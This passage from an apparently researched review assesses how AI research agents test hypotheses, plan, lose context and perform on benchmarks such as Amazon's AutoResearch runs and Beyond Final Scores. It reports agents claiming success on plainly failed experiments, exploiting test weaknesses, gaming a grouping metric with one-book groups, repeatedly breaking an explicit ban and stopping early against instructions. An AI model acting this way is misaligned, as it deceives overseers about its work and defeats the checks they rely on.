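Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing a law keeps models from accepting an altered version of it. The table supports this, but less strongly than the drop to zero suggests. Many formulas fit the results of four experiments, so a model that finds a historical law from them must be relying on prior knowledge. Success also fell by more than half when the recent relations were altered, even though the models shouldn't have known either version, so the altered formulas are probably harder in themselves. Stronger evidence that prior knowledge hurts is that models did worse on altered historical laws than on altered recent relations, although the historical alterations might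 have been more difficult.

Exact matching is also a harsh standard, because a formula that is slightly too general counts as a failure. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) therefore counts separately the cases in which the chosen formula includes the true law as a special case.

Letting the models choose their own experiments helped only some of them. On altered recent relations, Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7% (from 7 to 12 of 72 attempts), while the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. The models also decided when to stop, so one that became confident too soon could end up with less useful data than the preset experiments provided. On altered historical laws, the best model succeeded in one of 60 attempts.

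Newer models have not closed the gap, though Astra seems to benefit somewhat from designing its own experiments. Earlier models took different tests, so the rate of improvement is hard to judge. The problem is often how a model responds to a result that contradicts its beliefs. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and others of agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields, which found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a contradictory result in only 26%. Claude Opus 5 tended to pick the same training recipe in ArchitectureIQ whichever dataset it saw, which may be a related problem.

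### The range of ideas

The same kind of bias could affect which projects an agent proposes. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to supply chains. They used five scaffolds, including The AI Scientist, each with five language models. For each idea, they gave the agent five related papers, called seed papers, and prompted it to propose something new. In four of the scaffolds, the agent could also search for more literature.

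Tang and Yang measured how much ideas differ by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A distance of 0 means two texts have the same embedding.

| | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords the next year | 28.5% | 36.5% |

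The human papers in the first row are the seed papers, and those in the other two rows are later papers that cite them. Agents' ideas were closer together in every field except mathematics. Combining different models or scaffolds widened the range a little, to about 0.57, so running several models on one topic doesn't remove the problem.

The ideas were new mostly in method. About 90% used a method absent from the seed papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. Given five papers on sparse attention, such an agent would probably propose another sparse pattern rather than ask which tokens a model needs. Tang and Yang don't compare the 10.5% with a figure for human papers, and many good human papers also apply a new method to an old question.

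Four of the five models were small open ones, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, proposed ideas close to papers cited about as often as the human follow-up work, while the other models' ideas were close to less-cited papers. But GPT-5.4 produced the narrowest range of ideas, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for human papers in the same areas. The citation measure is a weak guide, because its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155 when Tang and Yang tried it on human papers.

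This doesn't make the average idea bad, and an agent that stays near the literature may be a sensible assistant for one researcher. But if thousands of people use similar agents, they will tend to explore the same nearby ideas and leave others untried. Some of the measured difference may come from writing style, since one model's texts tend to sound alike whatever their subject.

### Supplying the assumptions from outside

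If a language model's own assumptions are unreliable, designers can write better ones into the software around it. *Model Discovery Agent*, for instance, considers only explanations that state an explicit mechanism. The language model can suggest mechanisms, but the system judges them by numerical inference and doesn't count the language model's confidence as evidence.

In inductive logic programming, a program searches a database of facts for logical rules that cover many of them. It considers only rules it can build from a vocabulary and set of templates fixed before the search begins, known as its language bias. Experts normally write the language bias by hand, which is slow. In *Robust Hypothesis Generation*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) propose having language models write it from ordinary text, which saves labour but leaves the model to choose the assumptions.

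A group led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has tried the approach with real experiments on baker's yeast. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, a paper in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A database holds about 60,000 facts about yeast, for example that cells without a certain gene are less resistant to lithium.
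2. Inductive logic programming searches these facts for patterns and produces 735 rules.
3. A linear regression links the rules to measured amounts of amino acids in yeast cells. This gives 1,933 hypotheses, each with a weight.
4. For each amino acid it investigates, the system selects the hypothesis with the highest weight. Language-model agents design an experiment to test it and translate the design into instructions for laboratory robots.
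5. The robots grow the yeast, and software analyses the results and stores them in a second database.

The logic program and the regression therefore generated the 1,933 hypotheses, and the language models worked out how to test a few of them.

One rule linked low resistance to lithium with low levels of the amino acid arginine, which suggested that adding arginine would protect the cells, but it didn't. Of the nine hypotheses that Brunnsåker and colleagues report, three correctly predicted whether the yeast would become more or less resistant. The added substance also built up inside the cells as expected in only one of those three cases, where arginine made caffeine more toxic. The other two predictions may have been right for a different reason from the one the system proposed.

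Some of these failures came from assumptions that people had written in. The regression assumed that a trait depends on how much of an amino acid a cell contains, and that the relationship is linear. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that neither need be true. Because the assumptions were explicit, the researchers could check each step and see, for example, that extra glutamate in the food hadn't raised the glutamate level in the cells. Such a check is much harder when the assumption is in a language model's weights. Stored results also saved work, since the team could test the ninth hypothesis with data from an earlier experiment.

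People still made most of the choices that determined what the system could discover. They selected the databases, kept only traits their laboratory could test, and decided to study how nutrients change the effect of harmful chemicals. They also set the form a hypothesis could take, and kept to simple hypotheses because the language models had trouble with ones that combined several conditions, sometimes getting the direction of an effect wrong. During the experiments, people reviewed plans for safety, prepared solutions, and moved some plates and files by hand.

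Yeast suits this method because biologists have spent decades recording its genes and traits in a standard vocabulary. An agent working on sparse attention has papers and code but no equivalent database. A fixed vocabulary would also make it harder to propose a new kind of explanation. Designers can still supply some of the assumptions about experiments. A scaffold could require an agent to list rival explanations before each run, state which result would count against the one it favours, and test two changes separately as well as together.

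## Planning weeks of work and keeping to the plan

A project that lasts weeks also requires the researcher to plan the order of experiments, then follow that order as results come in or change it for a good reason. Language models can now write short research plans that experienced researchers rate about as highly as plans written by people. The models are weaker at judging whether a plan is feasible, and agents often deviate from their plans without detecting it.

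### What a usable plan contains

The table shows what the sparse-attention researcher would need, besides a list of good experiments, to plan her six weeks and 1,000 GPU-hours.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependency: what has to finish before something else can start | The pilot with nearby tokens has to wait until the same small model passes the distant-fact test with full attention |
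| Milestone: a result to have by a certain date | Scores for both versions by the end of week two |
| Decision point: a choice with a rule set in advance | In week four, drop the nearby-tokens pattern if its error is still more than 2% above full attention's |
| Contingency: what to do if something goes wrong | If a large run crashes, test two patterns instead of three |
| Resource estimate: the time, money and equipment needed | Nine 100-hour runs take 37.5 days on one GPU, or 12.5 days on three |

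The last row shows why a budget in GPU-hours isn't enough. The nine runs fit within the 1,000 hours, but with a single GPU they would take up nearly the whole project. The decision point would have helped her in week four, when tuning kept narrowing the gap without closing it. The 2% margin is arbitrary, but if she sets it before tuning, she can't choose it to suit the result.

### Scoring written plans

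*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models turn an idea into a plan. It used 200 papers that ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had singled out for presentation, excluding any that had appeared online before GPT-5's training data ended. For each paper, OpenAI's o4-mini extracted the idea and the plan, then wrote a rubric of yes/no questions about what any reasonable plan for that idea should include. The model under test saw only the idea, and o4-mini graded its plan against the rubric. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when models got a one-line instruction and a list of section titles.

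| Model | Literature | Methods | Experiments | Average of all five sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.7 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 50.2 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 10.9 | 19.3 |

Letting models search for papers worked no better than giving them clearer instructions, partly because the models filled their plans with irrelevant details from the papers they found. Giving them up to three relevant papers chosen in advance helped, mostly with the mid-range models.

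The grading seems reliable, since o4-mini agreed with people on about 91% of questions in a check of ten plans. The questions are more debatable because they are based on how one team pursued the idea. One paper measured how much a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, reduces the quality of the model's answers. One question in its rubric was whether the plan examined the effect of task difficulty. GPT-5 had suggested checking whether jailbreaks do more harm to multi-step reasoning, but its plan got no credit for that question. A plan that scores 62% therefore isn't necessarily missing 38% of what a sound plan needs.

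Huang and colleagues also left out timelines and logistics, because a model can't easily work them out from an idea. So their benchmark tests whether a model can choose suitable methods and comparisons, but it barely tests whether a model can schedule the work.

*AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, compares research plans, including schedules, written by people and by language models. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan with up to five phases and a time for each. Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a plan for each project from the same material in a single attempt. Four physicists and two newer models then scored the 32 plans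 blind on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Plans written by | Physicists' score | Claude Opus 4.8's score | ChatGPT Pro 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| AI assistants | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The two models preferred AI-written plans by almost a point. Removing the names didn't hide the style, and both models correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans, while the physicists were right about three-quarters of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, and the physicists often disagreed with each other, so the physicists' scores may not be correct. Still, an agent that asks another model to check its plan will probably get a favorable review.

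The physicists rated the AI plans lowest on feasibility, timeline and risk, at 3.2, compared with 3.5 to 3.8 on the other three aspects. They noticed unrealistic timelines, often in round numbers, and methods unrelated to the project. The researchers' own plans scored only slightly higher on this aspect, at 3.3.

The equal averages also depend on how much effort each researcher put in. The physicists preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans had their largest lead where the human plan was unusually thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of this correlation is expected because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so it would shrink as the human score rose even if all the AI plans were equally good.

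### Training models to plan

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to improve a model as well as to test it. A language model read published papers and extracted from each one a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan. The machine-learning training set had 6,872 goals. The open model Qwen3-30B then wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The copy could see the requirements, which made grading easier than planning. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and making efficient use of money and effort. The reward was

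$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{total requirements}} - \text{penalty}$$

with a penalty of 1 if the plan was over 750 words or in the wrong format. Without a limit, plans had grown much longer during training, because a longer plan has more chances to meet each requirement.

To check the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

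| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The last two rows matter most for a project with a fixed budget. Each requirement rewards including something, and only the guideline on efficiency rewards leaving something out. Qwen's frozen copy applied that guideline badly. By its own grading, the plans became more efficient during training, but by the grading of Claude Sonnet 4, which the team used as an independent grader, they became less efficient. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps, so the team used the model from step 100.

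Training on published plans made two models worse at planning. When Goel and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate plans extracted from papers, the share of requirements it met fell from 12% to 3%, while training with rubric rewards raised it to 30%. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also got worse, and invented more of its references, after training on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans. The quality of the extracted plans may partly explain these results, since Goel and colleagues describe theirs as vague summaries that left out important details.

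All three studies judged plans without carrying them out. Si and colleagues found that AI-written ideas scored lower after people had carried them out, and the same could happen to plans, particularly if feasibility is their weak point.

### Lost context

A model can use only what is in its context, the text it receives before producing the next token, and the context has a maximum length. In a long project, the logs, code and results soon exceed that limit. The scaffold then has to delete old material or replace it with a summary, which is called compaction.

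A summary can lose a detail that matters later. For example, it might record that the nearby-tokens pattern failed the distant-fact test but omit that the same tiny model also failed with full attention. The agent would then reject the pattern for no good reason, and more careful reasoning couldn't recover the missing result.

Keeping the full history in context also causes problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes tests in which web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% of the time when the same task came within a long history, even though the information they needed was still in the context. Software agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed.

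Frequent compaction can therefore help even when there is room left in the context window. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) builds on the observation that the same model reasons more reliably with a short context than with a long one. In its method, the model writes a summary after every stretch of reasoning and continues from that summary alone. The results depend on the quality of the summaries, so the method also trains the model to write better ones.

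Agents can sometimes fix such problems themselves. In *Auto-RecSys* (2026), a system that runs experiments on industrial recommendation models, background agents monitored training jobs that lasted for days. The agents kept failing after three to five hours because every check added more text until the context overflowed. The system found the cause and wrote a replacement that starts each check with a fresh context.

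### Early mistakes

An unnoticed early mistake can make later work wrong even if the agent does that work correctly. If the sparse-attention researcher's full-attention baseline contains a bug, every later comparison against it is wrong, although each one may look reasonable by itself. This is worse than the failures to be expected on any long task, where small risks add up even when each step is no riskier than the last.

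*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents on simulated tasks where the outcome of every action was certain. Agents that chose one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents that looked ahead, by working out where a series of actions would lead, recovered much more often. Looking ahead is harder in research because the agent has to predict the results of experiments it hasn't run.

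To recover from a mistake, an agent also has to find it. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models read records of agents' work and judged each step. On the longest records, their ability to find the first error fell more than their accuracy on individual steps. An agent reviewing a month of its own work might therefore notice that something is wrong but be unable to tell when it began.

Small models often make such mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one clear error in 96% of runs on one test of multi-step tool use and 79% on another, and had limited success in correcting them. Frontier models do better, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, raises the possibility that their remaining errors are harder to fix. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but those it makes may lie deeper in its reasoning, where it is least likely to find them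 by rereading its work. If so, agents would need outside checks, such as a test with a known answer, even as models improve.

### Learning from its own errors

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Almost every model could do one step perfectly. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, had to answer without reasoning first, it had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

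To find out why, the team rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, so length was not the only problem. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so a model with many mistakes in its history tends to make more. Models with over 200 billion parameters kept nearly perfect accuracy when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

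When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, they no longer did worse after earlier mistakes. They did equally well on turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the scaffold deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh.

That leaves the question open for research, where an agent usually rereads a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that reason before answering. They showed each model a wrong solution, told it to check the solution, and then asked for a new one. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

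| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

This result comes from a small number of problems, and on three other sets from mathematics competitions, GPT-5's score changed by between +1 and -6 points. The effect on the best models is therefore small and uneven, but smaller open models lost a lot of accuracy, and telling them plainly that the attempt was wrong didn't restore it. In a number puzzle where the team could compare the structure of solutions, new answers still resembled the wrong attempt.

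Leaving failed attempts in the context can make an agent more likely to repeat the same mistake, but if they are deleted, the agent may try the same approach again. A short note that an approach failed, and why, is a reasonable compromise. Auto-RecSys keeps such notes in ordinary language, for example that a feature's name in the running program differs from its name in the database.

### Instructions that lose their force

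An agent may also stop following instructions it received at the start. This could happen because an instruction makes up a smaller share of the context as the run continues, a summary omits or weakens it, or a recent error message seems more urgent. For example, an agent told to tune the baseline as carefully as the sparse model might do so in week one, then stop after several crashes because the summary includes only the crashes.

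Evidence that this happens in research is mostly anecdotal. When a model breaks an instruction, it is also hard to tell from a log whether the instruction had stopped influencing the model or the model would have broken it anyway. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same instruction and the same decision at different points in a run.

Several of these problems had shrunk by 2026. When models reasoned before each answer, earlier errors no longer affected later answers in the simple addition task, and a wrong attempt at a mathematics problem only slightly affected GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors. Progress on remembering what has already failed is less evident, as a long run at Amazon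 with Claude models from 2026 shows.

### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an attempt by the research group Lossfunk to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers with little human help. The ideas were about world models (models that predict how an environment will respond to actions), several agents learning together, and AI safety. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the hypotheses, plans and evaluation, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the code and the papers.

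Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. Lossfunk lists six recurring problems:

- The agents used outdated software from their training data, even when instructed to use newer versions.
- When something went wrong, they simplified the method instead of fixing the cause.
- They forgot earlier decisions and settings. Some baselines used different settings from those in the plan.
- They reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, for instance when the error was exactly zero because the output was meaningless.
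- They lacked practical knowledge of the field, such as which settings would be absurd for a six-hour limit on a GPU.
- They designed weak experiments, for example with a single run and no check for random variation.

The second problem was the main reason the work departed from the plan. In one project, the plan was to build a system that searches through possible future actions and learns from the search. Training kept exceeding its time limit, so the agent gradually replaced this system with a standard method that doesn't search. In another, a mistake in the baseline led the agent to abandon the project's main idea. Each simplification got the code running again, so the agent had no obvious reason to stop, but the final experiment no longer tested the original hypothesis.

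A simple check could have caught some of this. In one case, the agent went on to test its hypothesis with a baseline that performed 95% below published results. A decision point that required the baseline to come close to those results would have stopped the project there.

The plan for the successful project was to detect jailbreaks by asking a model the same thing several times and treating inconsistent answers as a warning sign. This didn't work, so the agents investigated why instead. They found that a well-trained model refuses harmful requests in nearly the same words each time, so its answers look consistent and therefore safe. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI system as the main author, accepted the resulting paper as a borderline case. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

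This was a good reason to depart from the plan, because the agents had learned something from the failure and the new question was worth asking. The project was also the easiest of the four to carry out. It required collecting and analysing answers but not training a model, so the agents could recover from mistakes. People still chose the ideas, gave some guidance and toned down the paper's claims. The study covers only four attempts and has no controlled comparisons, so it can't show how common each problem is. The models it used date from 2025.

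### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test, twelve weeks of experiments by the team behind Amazon's book recommendations. The team used AutoResearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Karpathy's experiments took five minutes each, while some of Amazon's took most of a day.

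The team used this method on two systems. One learns which books are similar so it can recommend six to a customer. Its score is how often those six include the customer's next purchase. The other sorts books into groups and subgroups, and its main score measures how similar the books in each group are.

| | Finding similar books | Grouping books |
|---|---|---|
| Time per experiment | 9–19 hours on several GPUs | 6–52 minutes on one GPU |
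| Number of experiments | More than 60 | More than 150 |
| Best score by hand | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best score with agents | 6.90% | 0.735 |

The first gain is somewhat overstated because 6.90% is the best score from the 11 dates on which the team tested the final model. The average was 6.18%, which is still 1.63 times the score achieved by hand.

An instruction file held the project's aims and the findings so far. For the similar-books system, the team kept this file in permanent storage so that each new job would start with the findings from earlier ones. The agent also received summaries of its most recent experiments and the full code of the best version. For the grouping system, a person updated the file between runs with known results and things to avoid.

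*What the agents failed to learn.* The file for the grouping system included a note that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) and should not be tested again. The agent still tested it at least six times across several runs, usually arguing that circumstances had changed. The similar-books agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the same forbidden file operation in its code six times in four experiments.

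Chandran and colleagues call this memory decay and attribute it partly to the limited context. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ban on 100 epochs was in a file written for the agent to follow. The agent either gave the ban too little weight or found a reason to ignore it. A program that rejects any run with 100 epochs would solve that problem, but better storage wouldn't.

The agents also had trouble dropping approaches that weren't working. One ran five experiments in a row on small changes to a design, though its scores hardly moved, and another tried the same kind of addition ten times with almost no benefit. They didn't weigh how informative an experiment might be against the time and computing power it needed, and treated a 15-hour run on several GPUs much like a 30-minute test.

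For the expensive system, the team added two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. One, the Code Fixer, corrects each program before it runs. On its first use it fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for over ten hours. The other, the Criticizer, suggests a different direction in a few sentences, but only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. The scaffold enforces this check, so the first agent doesn't have to notice that it is stuck. The team found that a window of three experiments reacted to noise, while a window of eight wasted too much compute.

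| Version of the similar-books system | Best score |
|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing settings only | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the code | 4.17% |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% |

The Criticizer's most useful suggestion was that the problem lay in the model's input data rather than its design. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments. But the table isn't a controlled comparison. Each version could build on the discoveries of the one before, so some of the gain might have come with more experiments anyway.

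In the grouping system, people redirected the agent. They also had to change how they measured success, because the agent had found that it could raise the score by creating more and more small groups, many with only one book. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. No experiment met all three targets for coherence, genre and group size. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflict, and a person designed a separate step to deal with this after the model had run. More than 150 failures make a conflict likely, but they don't prove it, especially because the agent tended to search near what it had already tried.

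The agents also made discoveries nobody had asked for. While testing something unrelated, the similar-books agent noticed that about 83% of books had no purchase data and so could never be recommended. It added a way to place these books using their descriptions, which raised coverage from about 17% to nearly the whole catalogue. It could do this because the team had included statistics about the data in its instructions.

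The team estimates that the agents saved about eight weeks of an engineer's time. The figure is hard to interpret because it counts the agents' failed and repeated experiments. Both main scores come from past data, and tests with real customers were still under way.

Over the twelve weeks, the agent planned only one experiment ahead, and its basic loop had no schedule, milestones or budget for the weeks to come. The grouping project went through four phases, but people started the last three. The first phase, the agent's own, raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691. This was most of the total gain, though some of it came from increasing the number of groups. The agent could keep improving a score for weeks in a direction someone had set, but when that direction stopped producing gains, a person or the Criticizer usually had to give it a new one.

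## Benchmarks that give a fixed goal and a compute budget

Amazon's agents raised their scores for weeks, but the project can't show how far an expert would have got with the same GPUs. A benchmark with a fixed goal and compute budget allows that comparison, because agents and experts start from the same material and use the same resources, and the same program scores their work.

### Short budgets and long budgets

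RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks as their budgets grew. The agents did better than the experts on small budgets but worse on large ones. *Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) notes the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents reproduce published papers. Agents probably lead on small budgets because they can try a dozen standard changes while a person is still reading the code.

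With results like these, whether an agent beats an expert depends on the budget. METR therefore proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and the expert make equal progress. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 does better than the expert on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. If the agent is ahead at every budget, it has no expenditure horizon.

METR later added RE-Bench to the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). By autumn 2026, the pattern from 2024 no longer held everywhere. On four of TasteVal's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 got better results than the experts for less money across the range of budgets Jaffe and Sherburn observed. But when METR tested somewhat older models on a problem that people had already spent two years optimising, experts were still the better choice for budgets above a few thousand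 dollars.

### What a final score leaves out

A final score doesn't show how much the agent spent to reach it. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) considers the raw score good enough when extra spending hardly changes it. If it changes the score a lot, the metric has to take the budget into account.

A final score also doesn't show where a run went wrong. An agent might score 0.5 because it chose a poor approach, because it coded a good one badly, or because it reached 0.9 and then made its program worse. To tell these causes apart, Li, Yang and colleagues followed seven models through 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), with three attempts per model at each task, for a total of 756 runs.

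Every task starts with a program that works but could be much better, and allows between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up software, ten are puzzles, seven involve training models, and four involve writing low-level GPU code in Nvidia's CUDA language. The final score, from 0 to 1, depends on how the result compares with the starting program and an expert's solution. The team also scored the program after each round of changes and calculated three measures from these records:

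- *Solution framing* shows how quickly the agent's best result improves. It takes the best score so far at each of 20 rounds and averages it over rounds 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20, with equal weight for each stage.
- *Execution* is the share of rounds that produce a program that runs and gives correct results, with a discount for errors in building it.
- *Feedback control* has two parts. One is the final score divided by the best score in the run. The other applies only if the score fell at some point, and is the share of the loss that the agent recovered, divided by the number of rounds it took. There is a further discount for extra trial and error between rounds.

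Suppose one agent reaches 0.7 in its first round and stays there, while another stays at 0.2 for ten rounds and then jumps to 0.7. Both have the same final score, but the first gets 0.7 for framing and the second gets (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.37.

| | Lowest of the seven models | Highest | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, average of three runs | 0.502 | 0.739 | 0.663 | 0.652 |
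| Final score, best of three runs | 0.668 | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.750 |
| Solution framing | 0.473 | 0.612 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.880 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.772 | 0.928 | 0.858 | 0.920 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest final, framing and execution scores. All seven models were good at producing working code, and differed more in how soon they found a good approach and whether they kept it. The gap between the top and bottom models was half as large when only each model's best run counted, so the weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably.

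GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same final score and identical framing scores, but they worked very differently. Gemini's first attempt scored 84% of its eventual best, and it averaged 2.5 scored rounds per run. GPT-5.5's first attempt scored 45% of its eventual best, and it averaged 10 rounds. Both stopped early, after a little over an hour on average, although they were instructed to use the full time.

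Gemini's higher score for feedback control is misleading. An agent that makes one attempt and stops gets a perfect 1, because its task score has no chance to fall. An agent whose task score reaches 0.8, falls to 0.5 and is back at 0.8 two rounds later gets 0.75. When task scores fell, GPT-5.5 got 61% of the possible credit for recovering, while Gemini got 32%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise reading the measure alongside the number of rounds.

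The framing measure has a weakness too, because a good idea doesn't raise the score until the agent has working code. A low score may therefore reflect poor coding. Framing was lowest, at 0.370, on the CUDA tasks, where models also had the most trouble writing correct programs. On the model-training tasks, execution averaged 98.5% but feedback control was only 0.743. The agents nearly always produced code that ran, but had trouble keeping their gains.

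### How new the solutions were

Li and colleagues also took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them by type. People then checked every solution it had labelled a novel approach, and only three kept the label. One came from Kimi K2.7 Code, which predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving. The other two came from GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0. All three used familiar components in an unusual way.

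The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known optimisations. Another 16 exploited a weakness in the test, for example by looking up an answer the agent had prepared in advance. Half of these 16 came from GPT-5.5.

The count of three may be slightly low, because nobody checked whether Opus 4.8 had put novel solutions in another group. It also needs a human comparison, because the goal in these tasks is a better score within hours, and an expert would probably combine known methods too.

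### When experience helped and when it misled

Li and colleagues measured whether an agent's earlier experiments help it choose the next one. They stopped runs near the middle and continued each in two ways, either with the same agent, which kept its memory and notes, or with a fresh copy that received only the current program, without notes or code comments. They then compared the next version of the program that each agent produced.

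Memory raised the average scores of six of the seven models, with gains from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi's average fell by 0.013, mainly because a few unfinished programs scored zero. In one sorting task, GPT-5.5 with memory moved on from a method it had already found to score badly, while the copy without memory went straight back to that method.

Memory could also preserve a mistake. In a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried a strong algorithm once but implemented it poorly. It took the slow result as evidence against the algorithm itself and gave it up. With this result in memory, it kept working on a weaker approach. The fresh copy tried the strong algorithm again, coded it correctly, and overtook the original.

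The team then tested whether lessons from one task helped with others. Each model wrote a short file about what had worked and failed in a finished task, then used it in three new runs on each of 19 other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, by 0.093 on average. Its file emphasised checking results and undoing bad changes, and the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Opus 4.7's average hardly changed. On one task it spent six rounds on caching, which had worked before, but the new inputs rarely repeated, so caching only added work. With three runs per task, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models mean little.

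One of DeepSeek's files describes a common research error. The task was to choose training examples that would make a small model better at following instructions. An early version scored 0.52 on 50 test questions, slightly above the untrained model's 0.48. With so few questions, the standard error was about 0.07, so the difference could easily have been chance. The agent spent six more rounds trying to repeat or beat that result. When it switched to the full set of 541 questions, it found that none of its training had improved the model. Another 50-question test would have been enough to cast doubt on the first result.

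Changes to the scaffold can prevent some of these errors. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold over four rounds, using three of the software tasks. The new version included an instruction to restore the best program before finishing and a reminder, after every five changes, to consider whether progress had stalled. In one task, a reminder led the agent to rewrite its Python code in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The new scaffold raised LongCat's average by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other software tasks, but produced no clear gain on other kinds of task.

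### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, published in October 2026, to minimize the effect of coding ability on the results. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task, searches the literature, describes an experiment in words and later reads a report of the results. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model sent the instructions.

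The eight tasks are private, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they didn't use. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is the trained model's average error across the languages. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share of unfiltered text, as a baseline for later choices. The Researcher might then test whether removing menus and spam helps, or how often to repeat the small amount of Zulu text.

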